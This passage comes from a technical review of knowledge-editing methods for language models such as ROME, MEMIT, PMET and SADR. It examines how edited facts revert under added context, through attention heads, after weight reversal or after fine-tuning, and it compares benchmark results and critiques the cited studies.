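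For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one linked word is FIBA, the international basketball federation, and its sentence is "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide." The researchers also wrote comparison sentences that do contain the subject or one of the objects. A few of the linked-word sentences still name an object because the linked word includes it, as "WikiProject Football" includes "football".

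Park and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the next 50 tokens contain the new object and not the original. The table shows success rates after 1,000 MEMIT edits.

| Added sentence contains | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 90.9% | 86.5% |
| The subject | 86.4% | 80.1% |
| The original object | 46.4% | 50.5% |
| The new object | 93.6% | 84.0% |
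| A word linked to the subject | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| A word linked to the original object | 72.7% | 71.0% |
| A word linked to the new object | 88.0% | 81.6% |

In Llama 3, naming the original object lowers success by 44.5 points, and using a word linked to it lowers success by 18.2 points. Copying can't explain most of the smaller drop, because the original object is rarely in the text. Copying may explain much of the difference between the two drops, although a name is also a stronger reminder than a linked word.

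The scoring makes it hard to say how many of these failures are reversions. An output also fails if it mentions neither object, or if it gives the new answer and mentions the original one later. One edited model's output placed Melilla in Europe, as intended, but failed because it then placed the city in the northernmost part of Africa.

A second test suggests that such late mentions are common. Success with words linked to the original object rose from 72.7% to 86.5% when the researchers scored only the first 10 tokens. If the tests were otherwise identical, about half of the failures in the longer test occurred because the original object appeared after the tenth token.

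The 10-token test also included controls. When random words replaced the linked ones, success was 88.2%, only 1.7 points higher than with the linked words. With unrelated sentences, it was 92.4%. The average probability of the new object was almost the same after linked words (70.6%) as after random ones (70.0%). In this format, a link to the original object did little to weaken the edited answer itself. It seems to have had more effect on what the model wrote afterwards.

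The link mattered more when the added sentence came from the user in a chat, where success was 73.9% with linked words and 85.2% with random ones. Park and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models give more weight to what users write.

### Where the original answer comes from in these tests

Park and colleagues tested whether the linked words attract attention by averaging the attention weights from the last token over all layers and heads. In unedited Llama 3, a word linked to the original object received more attention than any other word in the sentence in 61.8% of cases, compared with 40.6% for random words and 21% expected by chance. After MEMIT edits, the figure for linked words was 59.1%, so the edits hardly changed the pattern.

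This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't block or remove any heads. An average over all heads also doesn't show which of them attend to the word or what information they carry from it.

Even if attention to the linked word brings back the original object, the model may not be recalling the edited fact. Park and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon. After a question about who develops the iPhone, the logit lens shows "Apple" rising in the later layers. The source could be a head that still links Tim Cook to Apple, or equally a head that links "iPhone" to Apple, like the one Geva and colleagues found for "iPod" in GPT-2 XL. Both would bypass the edited weights, but only the first would show that the original fact about Tim Cook survives outside them. Putting the same question before "Satya Nadella works for" would help distinguish the two.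 If "Apple" rose as much there, the head that links "iPhone" to Apple would be the more likely source.

Prompts that express doubt don't show any more clearly whether the original answer returns. Cao and colleagues tested two kinds on 120 edits. According to *SAKE* (2025), one kind casts doubt on the new object in repetitive wording, and the other says outright that the old object is correct. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new object in 36% of cases after the repetitive prompts and 7% after those that named the old object. For LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 3% and 41%. The score counts only new objects, and the repetitive prompts often make models repeat their input, so a low score doesn't mean that the original answer came back.

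### Making the edit hold across contexts

Park and colleagues also found direct signs that MEMIT edits make the subject's vector depend more on the surrounding text. They compared the vectors at the last subject token under 15 different added sentences. After the edits, these vectors were further apart than in the unedited model, especially in later layers.

Their editing method, CoRE, tries to prevent this. MEMIT searches for the new value using short passages that begin with common words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE uses 15 passages that contain the subject, the original object or the new object, and adds a penalty:

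L_prefix = (λ / LD) Σ_ℓ Σ_(i<j) ‖h_i^ℓ − h_j^ℓ‖²

h_i^ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ under passage i, L is the number of layers in the sum, D is the length of the vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the hidden states differ from one passage to another.

When the added text contained words linked to the original object, CoRE raised Llama 3's success rate from 72.7% to 83.1%. When the text contained the object's name, the rate rose from 46.4% to 55.4%. Without added text, the gain was only 1.5 points. Mistral showed similar improvements.

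CoRE builds on MEMIT and, like it, leaves the attention weights unchanged. An editor can therefore prevent some of these failures without changing the heads, as one would expect if the added text weakens the edit at the subject. The heads may still contribute to the failures, because CoRE's search includes passages that name the original object and so may find a value strong enough to outweigh what the heads add. Even so, nearly half of the edits in Llama 3 failed when the added sentence named the original object, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* still lists superficial editing as an open problem.

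## Evidence from undoing edits: the original fact is suppressed more than erased

Adding text to the prompt can bring back the original answer, but the added text may have supplied it. Researchers can instead keep the prompt the same and undo the edit inside the model. If the original answer then returns, it must come from the remaining weights.

### One mask for many edits

The method in *One Mask to Rule Them All* deletes some of the weights in the edited matrix Ŵ and keeps the rest. A mask K, with a one or a zero for every weight, records which weights to delete. The model then uses

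Ŵ ⊙ K

where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. A zero deletes the whole weight, including the part that was there before the edit.

The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits from CounterFact, covering ten relations. Each edit had its own edited matrix, and only the mask changed during training. The training penalised masks that failed to make the original object about 20 times as likely as the new one, or that deleted more than 10% of the weights. It also kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. They then tested the mask on 1,700 other edits to the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on a different batch of 1,000.

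An edit counts as reversed if the original object is again more likely than the new one. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts on which the masked model and the unedited model predict the same next word.

| Method | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top word as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
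| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without a mask, the original object was more likely than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 on ten relations outside the training set. A mask that only deletes weights is unlikely to contain the answers to facts it was not trained on, so the remaining weights must still favour many of the original objects.

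However, the reversal rate only compares the probabilities of two words, and both may be low. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original objects an average probability of just 4.5%, so on many prompts it had no confident answer to restore. The edited LLaMA-3.2 gave the new objects an average probability of only 0.02%, which is hard to reconcile with successful edits. The researchers may have scored a form of the word that the model rarely produces, such as one without the space before it.

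### What the mask deletes

This mask does not work mainly by deleting the weights that carry the edit. Only 18% of the weights it deletes are among those that ROME changed most. According to the paper, the average change at the deleted positions is about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix.

The masked layer's output for a key k is

(Ŵ ⊙ K)k = Ŵk − Dk

where D contains the deleted weights. Most of the edit's own changes are still in Ŵ. The mask may therefore work partly as a second edit, with Dk cancelling something that ROME edits have in common. This would explain why one mask works on so many facts, but it makes the mask a less direct way of finding where an edit resides.

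Choosing which weights to zero by how much the edit changed them also works. Zeroing the 30% that changed most reversed over 90% of edits, but it deleted about three times as many weights as the mask did.

The masks also affect perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. ROME had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. After MEMIT edits to LLaMA-3.2, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

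### Why reversal doesn't identify the route

Subtracting ROME's update from the edited matrix Ŵ would give back the original matrix W, and with it all of the unedited model's answers. Anything that cancels most of the update without doing much other damage should therefore restore many of those answers, whether the original fact was stored in W, in other MLP layers or in attention heads.

Reversal therefore shows that the fact is recoverable, but not which components supply it or whether an ordinary context brings it back in the same way. A prompt can't delete weights, so it can only change the key that enters the edited matrix, or what later heads and MLP layers read and add. Baser and colleagues recovered original answers with a learned prefix, which is closer to an ordinary context because it left the edited weights in place, but they had trained the prefix to recover those answers.

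*One Mask to Rule Them All* also tests removing whole groups of weights at once, either by zeroing them or by restoring their values from before the edit. Reversing 90% of edits required zeroing or restoring 90% to 100% of the matrix. With restored values this is unsurprising, since the result is nearly the original matrix. With zeroed weights, it would mean that the original object usually ranks above the new one even when the edited MLP layer contributes almost nothing, so the original object's advantage would have to come from other layers. A useful follow-up would be to zero the whole matrix and count how often the model actually answers with the original object.

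### Removing an edit without knowing what it was

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, undo edits without training a mask or using the original weights. They apply singular value decomposition to the edited matrix and order its parts by size. ROME's update is a single large part, so it should dominate the first few parts. In GPT-2 XL, the largest part points in almost the same direction as the update (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3 8B, the update is spread over several of the largest parts.

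The researchers drop the k largest parts and keep the rest:

W̃ = Σ_(i>k) σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

They tested this on 310 ROME edits. The table uses the value of k that worked best for each model on those same edits, so the results are slightly optimistic.

| Model | Parts dropped | Next token matches the unedited model | New object still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
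| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Undoing an edit removes the new output more often than it restores the original one. In Llama 3, about 14% of prompts produced neither. The gap is wider for MEND. Dropping only the largest part reduced the new object to less than 1% of cases, but restored the original next token in 74% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 71% in GPT-J.

A reversed model can also match the unedited model's token without recalling the fact. For "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at", the unedited Qwen2.5 had continued with an age instead of a place, and the reversed model did the same. Reversing an edit that placed the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow made GPT-2 XL answer "Athens, Greece" again, and both prompts count equally as successes. In another example, Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after the attempted reversal.

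MEMIT edits were harder to reverse in Qwen2.5, where the best result was 55%. Reversing AlphaEdit edits required removing far more parts. In Llama 3, Youssef and colleagues had to drop 2,162 parts from each edited matrix, more than half its total, to restore 64% of next tokens. The model still produced many of its original outputs after this large deletion, which suggests that those outputs depend little on the strongest parts of the edited matrices. But many of the matches may be generic continuations, such as "the city of".

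### Edits that fade after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also remove edits unintentionally. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks, mostly common-sense questions. The effect varied widely. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning barely affected 1,000 MEMIT edits on ZsRE, whose success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.7%. In Llama 2 7B, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact fell from 99.1% to 52.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

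On CounterFact, an edit counts as failed if the model gives the original object at least as much probability as the new one, even if it answers with neither. Cheng and colleagues give three examples of edits that were erased by fine-tuning. One edit had changed the origin of the television series *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered India again. Another had changed Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and the model then answered London. In the third, about the family to which a group of lichens belongs, the answer was also neither the original nor the new one. The researchers suggest that models often fall back on a common word of the right kind, but they don't count how often each outcome occurs.

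They also fine-tuned only the layers that AlphaEdit had not edited, and the success rate for 1,000 edits in Llama 2 still fell from 100% to 60%. An edit therefore depends on the unedited layers too. This isn't specific evidence for attention heads, because fine-tuning the layers below an edit can change the keys that reach it, which weakens the edit's effect.

The paper concludes that tuning only some layers removes more edits than tuning all of them. That is doubtful, because its results for tuning all layers of Llama 2 contradict each other. After 1,000 edits, one table gives a success rate of 91%, while another gives 49% to 57%, depending on the type of fine-tuning.

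Edits that faded had changed the model's internal vectors less than edits that lasted. This fits the idea that a new answer persists by outweighing the old one, which would make an edit with a small margin easier to reverse.

### How the new answer reaches the end of the prompt

*One Mask to Rule Them All* also proposes how successful edits work, based on how much each layer adds to an object's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layer that ROME edits adds 4.55 to the new object's logit, about 35 times the 0.13 it adds to the original object's logit in the unedited model. Attention layers above it then contribute much more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution grows less, but attention contributions rise sharply in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT edits produce a similar late rise in both models.

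The mask removes the late rise in attention contributions. In LLaMA-3.2, it also removes a rise in late MLP contributions, which suggests that those MLP layers were responding to information that attention had brought in. Otherwise, MLP layers above the edited ones behave much as they did before the edit.

The researchers call the mechanism overattention, meaning that later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal. The logit contributions they measured don't establish this alone, because a head's contribution to the new object can also grow when its attention weight stays the same but the subject's vector contains more of the new object. Other work on attention drift has found that edits do raise attention to the edited subject.

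The claim that later MLP layers still encode the original fact also needs more support. The evidence is that their contributions to the new object in the edited model follow roughly the same curve as their contributions to the original object in the unedited model. But the curves would also look alike if these layers contributed little to either answer, or if they amplified whichever answer they received.

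To test whether edits need this mechanism, the researchers kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The drop was similar across relations, so the mask seems to block something general. But ROME chooses Ŵ so that Ŵk* equals the target value v*. If its formula doesn't account for the mask, the masked matrix will return a different value, and some edits will fail for that reason alone. Repeating the test with random masks of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to this mask. Since 38% of the edits still succeeded, ROME can sometimes work without the deleted weights.

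Other editing methods may not need an unusually strong signal. Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of a model to name the new object when given only the edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. This worked for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model, but for less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits. They suggest that the new object is less prominent in AlphaEdit's weights. AlphaEdit's edits still succeed on ordinary prompts, but they often fail when Xie and colleagues add misleading text. The original answer can evidently return whether or not the new object is easy to recover from the edited weights.

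### Attribution in edited models

Cao and colleagues provide separate evidence that attention delivers the new answer. They compared ROME and MEMIT with fine-tuning and with in-context editing, which puts the new fact and 16 worked examples in the prompt and changes no weights. For each method, they analysed about 50 successful and 50 failed edits, using only facts that the unedited model knew. They scored each attention or MLP output c at the last position by how much it changed the log-probability of a word y:

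C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream before the output is added. They then subtracted the same score in the unedited model.

Middle and late attention supplied most of the new object's gain even with in-context editing, which has no edited matrix to produce an oversized signal. Late attention therefore seems to be how an answer usually reaches the last position, whatever its source. MLP layers added very little to the gain in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in LLaMA2-7B.

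Cao and colleagues report that middle attention and MLP layers suppress the original object. This result is harder to interpret, because their measure can't distinguish active suppression from competition. Probabilities sum to one, so a layer that only raises another word's logit also lowers the original object's probability.

In the edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, suppose these are the only two possible words and basketball's logit is 2 higher than baseball's. A head then adds 4 to baseball's logit and nothing to basketball's. Basketball's probability falls from 88% to 12%, which gives the head a score of −2 for basketball. But basketball's logit hasn't changed, and if a later component adds enough to it, basketball will become the more likely answer again.

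A negative score can also mean that a component used to promote the original object and has stopped doing so. This may better explain the scores of the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, because those layers added too little to the new object to push the original one down much by competition. An edited model can therefore show "suppression" without any component writing against the original object.

### Why late heads can promote either answer

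Late attention thus promotes the new object when an edit works, but Xie and colleagues found that zeroing certain late heads weakens the original object when an edit fails. These findings are compatible if the heads carry whichever answer is stronger in what they read. A head favours the original object o over the new object o* when this sum over tokens is positive:

Σ_j α_j x_j W_VO (u_o − u_(o*))

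The sign of the sum can change between prompts because the attention weights α_j and the vectors x_j change, even though the head's weights W_VO stay the same.

The same attention head could help an edit on one prompt and undermine it on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that per unit of attention the vector at "United States" favours the new president by 4 and the vector at "Joe Biden" in the added question favours Biden by 6. On the plain prompt, a head that gives the country a weight of 0.6 favours the new president by 2.4. With the question added, the head might give 0.3 to the country and 0.4 to Biden's name. The country then contributes 1.2 towards the new president and the name contributes 2.4 towards Biden, so the head favours Biden by 1.2, even though the edit at the country is as strong as before.

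Some direct support for this comes from the circuit that Yao and colleagues traced, where a mover head wrote "controller" before a ROME edit and "Intel" after it, though its weights had not changed. The mask provides broader evidence because it changes only the edited MLP layer but returns attention contributions in later layers to nearly their original pattern.

In the failed edits, Xie and colleagues found that the original object still ranked below the new one at the last subject token in the early layers, even with the added text. A head that just copied the stronger answer from that token would have written the new object, so the simplest version of the idea doesn't explain these failures. The support for the original object must come from the added text, from the head's own weights, or from changes at the subject in later layers. If it comes from the head's own weights, the head is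 an alternative recall route.

It is also uncertain whether the same heads play both roles, because Cao and colleagues measured whole attention layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, while Xie and colleagues studied individual heads in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5. A first test could examine head 20 in layer 27 of LLaMA3-8B, one of the heads whose output strongly favoured original objects in the failed edits. If it writes the new object on the plain edit prompt and the original one after the added text, it is carrying whichever answer is stronger. If it contributes nothing on the plain prompt, the added text has activated a head that the plain prompt does not use. If it writes the original object on both, the account is wrong for that head, which always works against the edit but is outweighed on ordinary prompts.

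The experimenter could also keep the prompt fixed and gradually reduce the edit's effect at the last subject token from full strength to zero. A head that carries whichever answer is stronger should switch from the new object to the original at some point. Copying couldn't explain the switch, because the original object never appears in the prompt.

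## Trials of editing methods that involve attention

If attention heads help restore original answers, an editing method that takes attention into account might prevent that. Researchers have tried several such methods, but most leave the late heads unchanged, and few of the trials measured how often the original answer returned.

### PMET uses attention but edits only MLP weights

PMET changes only MLP weights and uses attention only in its search for the new value, although people often describe it as a method that edits attention.

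Li and colleagues wanted to fix an imprecision in MEMIT. MEMIT makes the MLP weights supply the whole change it wants in the subject's vector, although that vector also contains what attention and the earlier layers wrote. PMET therefore looks for two separate changes in the highest edited layer, L, one to the attention output and one to the MLP output:

x_L = x_(L−1) + (a_L + δ_a) + (m_L + δ_m)

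Gradient descent adjusts δ_a and δ_m together until the model predicts the new object, using the same kind of penalty as ROME. PMET then discards δ_a and keeps v = m_L + δ_m as the target for the MLP weights.

The formula for the weight change is MEMIT's, but PMET spreads the gap R between wanted and current values differently over the edited layers:

MEMIT: R_l = (V₁ − W₀K₁) / (L − l + 1)

PMET: R_l = (V₁ − W₀K₁) / √(L − l + 1)

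With six edited layers, the edit to the lowest one is meant to supply about 41% (1/√6) of the gap instead of a sixth. Li and colleagues think that spreading the change evenly loses too much of the new information.

They left the attention weights unedited because of an experiment on GPT-J with 1,209 factual prompts. At the last position, they compared the vector entering each attention or MLP layer with that layer's output. Above layer 15, the MLP comparison stabilized while the attention comparison kept changing. They concluded that attention weights mainly hold general patterns for extracting knowledge, and a small amount of factual knowledge. This evidence is indirect, because attention outputs could change in the same way if a head retrieved answers stored in its own weights.

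Their ablations are more informative. The table shows results for 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
| No attention term in the search | 98.9% | 89.0% | 71.6% |
| Attention output weights updated too | 99.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Even spread over layers | 96.7% | 78.4% | 77.3% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

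When PMET also updated the attention output weights, generalization rose by 0.7 points and specificity fell by 2.8 points. The pattern was the same with 1,000 and 5,623 edits. So there seems to be little to gain from changing attention in the layers that PMET edits. But the ablation provides almost no evidence about the heads that Xie and colleagues linked to returning answers. Those heads are in late layers and write at the last position, whereas PMET edits fairly low layers and its edit takes effect at the last subject token.

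How much the attention term helps is also uncertain. Removing it lowered generalization by 3.8 points at 10,000 edits but raised it by half a point at each of the two smaller edit counts. Removing the square-root spread lowered generalization much more, by 14.4 points, to well below MEMIT's, so PMET's lead on paraphrases depends heavily on how it distributes the change.

Discarding δ_a could even do harm. The search finds a value that produces the new object when the attention output is also changed, but the edited model doesn't include that change. The new object's lead over the original might therefore be smaller than it was during the search.

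### Original answers return more often after PMET

Xie and colleagues included PMET in their tests with added text about the original object. The table shows the share of CounterFact cases in which the model went back to the original answer after editing with PMET or MEMIT.

| Model | Added text | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Wikipedia summary | 52.8% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Repeated name | 40.2% | 66.7% |
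| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Question | 37.2% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wikipedia summary | 34.5% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Repeated name | 30.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Question | 37.0% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Wikipedia summary | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Repeated name | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Question | 66.3% | 65.2% |

PMET does worse than MEMIT in seven of the nine settings and slightly better in two, both in the larger Qwen model. Even in those two, the original object was more likely than the new one at least as often after PMET as after MEMIT.

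MEMIT's failures helped determine the test set and PMET's did not, which should make MEMIT look worse. The choice of prompts therefore can't explain MEMIT's lead over PMET, and the true gap may be wider.

On ZsRE facts the order is mostly reversed, and PMET gave the original answer less often than MEMIT in seven of nine settings. Some of that improvement is only apparent. With repeated names in Qwen2.5-14B, the model returned to the original answer in 19% of cases after PMET and 67% after MEMIT. But the original object was still more likely than the new one in 81% of cases after PMET and 71% after MEMIT, so after PMET the model must often have given neither answer. The percentages for this model are also consistent with test sets of only 15 to 22 prompts.

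Xie and colleagues traced attention heads after ROME and MEMIT edits but not after PMET edits, so it is unknown why the original answer returned more often with PMET on CounterFact. PMET's edits may be weaker, giving the new answer a smaller lead over the original that late heads could more easily reverse. In LLaMA3-8B, on the facts tested with Wikipedia text, ROME and MEMIT scored 94% to 95% on paraphrases, and the original answer returned in 53% to 55% of cases. PMET and AlphaEdit scored 84% to 86% on paraphrases, and the original answer returned in 70% to 73% of cases. This pattern did not hold when the added text was questions, where AlphaEdit had the lowest paraphrase score of the four methods but the original answer also returned least often.

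### Changing attention output matrices

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Knowledge Updates* that editing only the MLP layers can leave outdated knowledge in the attention layers. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, updates the weights of both.

They first ran the noise-and-restore test on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts. Restoring MLP outputs helped most in the middle layers at the last subject token, while restoring attention outputs helped most in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last subject tokens. This agrees with what Choe and colleagues found in a smaller Qwen model. In both studies, it remains unclear whether early attention stores facts or only helps to recognise the name.

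IntAttn-Edit treats the attention output matrix as a store of keys and values, just as ROME treats the MLP output matrix. The key is the combined output of the heads before this matrix, and the value is what the matrix returns. The formula for the change is the same as for the MLP. A balance factor α then determines how much of each change to apply:

α = Σ_attn LD / (Σ_MLP LD + Σ_attn LD)

Ŵ_MLP = W_MLP + (1 − α)Δ_MLP

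Ŵ_attn = W_attn + αΔ_attn

LD measures how far restoring one layer brings back the right answer's lead over a common wrong answer, with 1 meaning full recovery. The researchers set α to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. They changed attention in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 3 to 6 of Mistral-7B, and changed the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 of both models.

The table shows results for 500 edits made at once, with MEMIT's score first and IntAttn-Edit's second. Portability is accuracy on questions that require the model to apply the new fact, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's prediction stays the same.

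| Model | Facts | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ZsRE | 83.6% → 86.2% | 54.2% → 55.4% | 32.8% → 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | WikiData counterfact | 72.2% → 77.8% | 43.1% → 46.0% | 32.8% → 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ZsRE | 91.1% → 92.1% | 54.7% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 34.4% |

The gains are consistent but small, and it isn't clear that they come from attention. The largest gain in edit success is in Mistral, where IntAttn-Edit applies only a tenth of the update it computes for attention. If the method worked by replacing facts stored in attention weights, one might expect a larger gain in Qwen, although Qwen also had less room to improve.

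Another possible explanation is that the balance factor, α, also shrinks the MLP update. With 500 edits in the same matrices, a smaller change may do less damage. Liu and colleagues found that moderate values of α worked best, but every increase in α both strengthens the attention update and weakens the MLP update. A useful control would keep the weaker MLP update and leave attention unchanged.

The trial also doesn't test the method's main motivation. It measures edit success, portability, locality and fluency, but not how often the original answer returns. A wrong answer to a portability question could be the original answer or a different one. IntAttn-Edit changes only early attention layers, so it leaves in place any link between the subject and the original object in the weights of late heads.

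### Adding a fixed correction to selected heads

In *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) introduced MEMAT, a method that can edit attention heads at any depth. They tested it on Aguila-7B, a model for English and Catalan, with 11,229 facts from CounterFact that they had translated into Catalan.

MEMAT begins with ordinary MEMIT edits. The researchers then feed the edited model statements that end in either the original or the new object. For each head, they train a small classifier to tell the two kinds of statement apart from that head's output at the last token. After 1,000 edits, the best heads reached about 80% accuracy, against 50% by chance, even when the edits were in one language and the statements in the other. MEMAT selects the most accurate heads and adds a learned vector ω_h to each one's output before the output matrix:

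(head output + ω_h) W_O

The search for these vectors raises the probability of the new objects, while penalising large corrections and changes to other predictions.

The same vector is added for every prompt, so it can't hold a separate answer for each of 1,000 facts. At most it can push the model in a general direction, for example towards whatever the MEMIT edits wrote. Tamayo and colleagues likewise suggest that the corrections help the model use the edited knowledge rather than inserting it again.

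Their measures come closer to the question of returning answers than those for IntAttn-Edit. Besides counting how often the new object beats the original one, they measure by how much:

magnitude = p(o*) − p(o)

They report improvements of more than 10% on such measures. A wider margin should make the original answer less likely to return. But they measured it only on edit prompts and paraphrases, so it is unknown whether the wider margin would hold when the text suggests the original object.

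Their work also adds to the evidence that edits depend on the exact subject tokens. MEMIT edits made in English or Catalan carried over to the other language much less well when the subject's name had different tokens in each. After an English edit, the model could therefore still give the original answer in Catalan even if attention heads played no part in recalling it.

### Editing early and late layers together

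*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEEP, which edits low and high layers in one procedure. The researchers had used the logit lens on 10,000 prompts in unedited LLaMA-7B to track the original object and the one an edit would install.

In the low layers, the original object rose in rank at the last subject token, while the new object's rank barely changed. In the middle layers, both rose steeply in rank at the last position, which is expected if attention extracts every answer of the right kind. In the layers just above, the original object gained probability while the new one dropped in rank. Shi and colleagues concluded that an editor should change the low and high layers and leave the extraction between them unchanged.

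JEEP searches for two vectors at once, δ′ for the last subject token in the low layers and δ* for the last position in the high layers. It minimises

−log p(o* | δ′, δ*) + β′‖δ′‖ + β*‖δ*‖ + α′D_KL

The first term favours the new object, the next two keep the changes small, and the last limits the effect on what the model predicts right after the subject. JEEP then writes both changes into MLP weights, starting with the low layers.

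One ablation edits attention instead of the MLPs in the high layers. Of these trials, it comes closest to changing the late heads through which the original answer might return. The table shows results for 10,000 CounterFact edits in LLaMA-7B.

| What the edit changes | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low MLPs and high MLPs (JEEP) | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% |
| Low MLPs and high attention | 99.0% | 86.6% | 73.8% |
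| Low MLPs only | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| High MLPs only | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| Low MLPs only, after a search for both changes | 95.4% | 77.5% | 75.4% |

Adding high-layer attention to the low-layer edit raised generalization by 6 points, slightly more than adding high-layer MLPs did. So the high-layer part of the edit seems to work about equally well in attention or MLPs. This doesn't show which of them holds the original fact, since Hase and colleagues found that edits often succeed in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

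Shi and colleagues didn't add text that suggests the original object. Running both versions on Xie and colleagues' prompts would directly test the attention route. If late heads restore the original object from their own weights, the version that edits high attention should revert less often than the one that edits high MLPs. But the added text could change the key at the last position, so the high-layer part of the edit might apply only weakly. RETS, which also edits at the last position, had a similar problem with paraphrases.

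Like PMET, the JEEP variant in the last row of the table searches for two changes and writes only one. It did worse than searching for the low-layer change alone (95.4% efficacy against 98.4%). This result supports the suspicion that discarding part of a solution weakens an edit, although PMET's two changes are in the same layer and at the same token.

Questions with several steps are another reason to edit more than the early layers. *CaKE* (2025) trains the model on such questions so that it learns to use the new fact wherever the reasoning requires it. Training on two-step questions also improved answers to longer ones. The gain was especially large for four-step questions, on which IFMET, the deeper-layer method of Zhang and colleagues, performed poorly.

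In one example, the edit changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, which makes London the right answer to the test question. The model answered London after CaKE, Moscow after MEMIT and Birmingham after AlphaEdit. Neither wrong answer is one you would expect from US citizenship, so these errors don't look like the original fact returning. Accuracy on such questions is therefore a poor measure of whether any method, including CaKE, stops the original answer from coming back.

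### Holding attention close to its original pattern

ROME can also make attention heads attend too much to the edited subject. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the resulting errors in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model tends to answer "New York" even when asked for the tower's colour. The new object appears where it doesn't belong, which is the opposite problem to the original answer returning.

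The researchers ran two tests on 1,683 facts. In one, they prompted the model for another fact about the edited subject. In the other, they put the edited statement before a question about a different subject, such as the Louvre. In GPT-J, the more an edit changed the attention weights at the last position, the more probable the new object became as a wrong answer (correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). When they restored the original attention weights in ten middle-to-upper layers, the new object's probability fell by 54% on one test and 90% on the other. This is good evidence that attention carries the edited signal too strongly on these prompts.

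Their remedy, SADR, adds a penalty to the search for the new MLP value v:

L_SADR(v) = mean over prompts of Σ_l Σ_(h∈H_l) D_KL(A_(l,h) ‖ A^v_(l,h))

A_(l,h) is the original pattern of attention from the last position in head h of layer l, and A^v_(l,h) is the pattern when the MLP outputs v. H_l contains only the heads that, with v, attend more to the last subject token than any head in that layer originally did. SADR therefore influences attention through the MLP value and doesn't change the attention heads' parameters.

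| Model | Method | Paraphrases | Other facts about the subject | Other subjects after the edited statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | – | 79.7% | 62.0% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.6% | 11.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-J | ROME with SADR | 96.4% | 27.8% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | – | 92.7% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 99.5% | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME with SADR | 96.9% | 47.7% | 58.5% |

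The last two columns give the share of cases in which the right answer is more likely than the new object. SADR repairs part of the damage but slightly lowers the scores on paraphrases. The unedited models also do fairly badly in the last column, because they can copy the new object from the edited statement.

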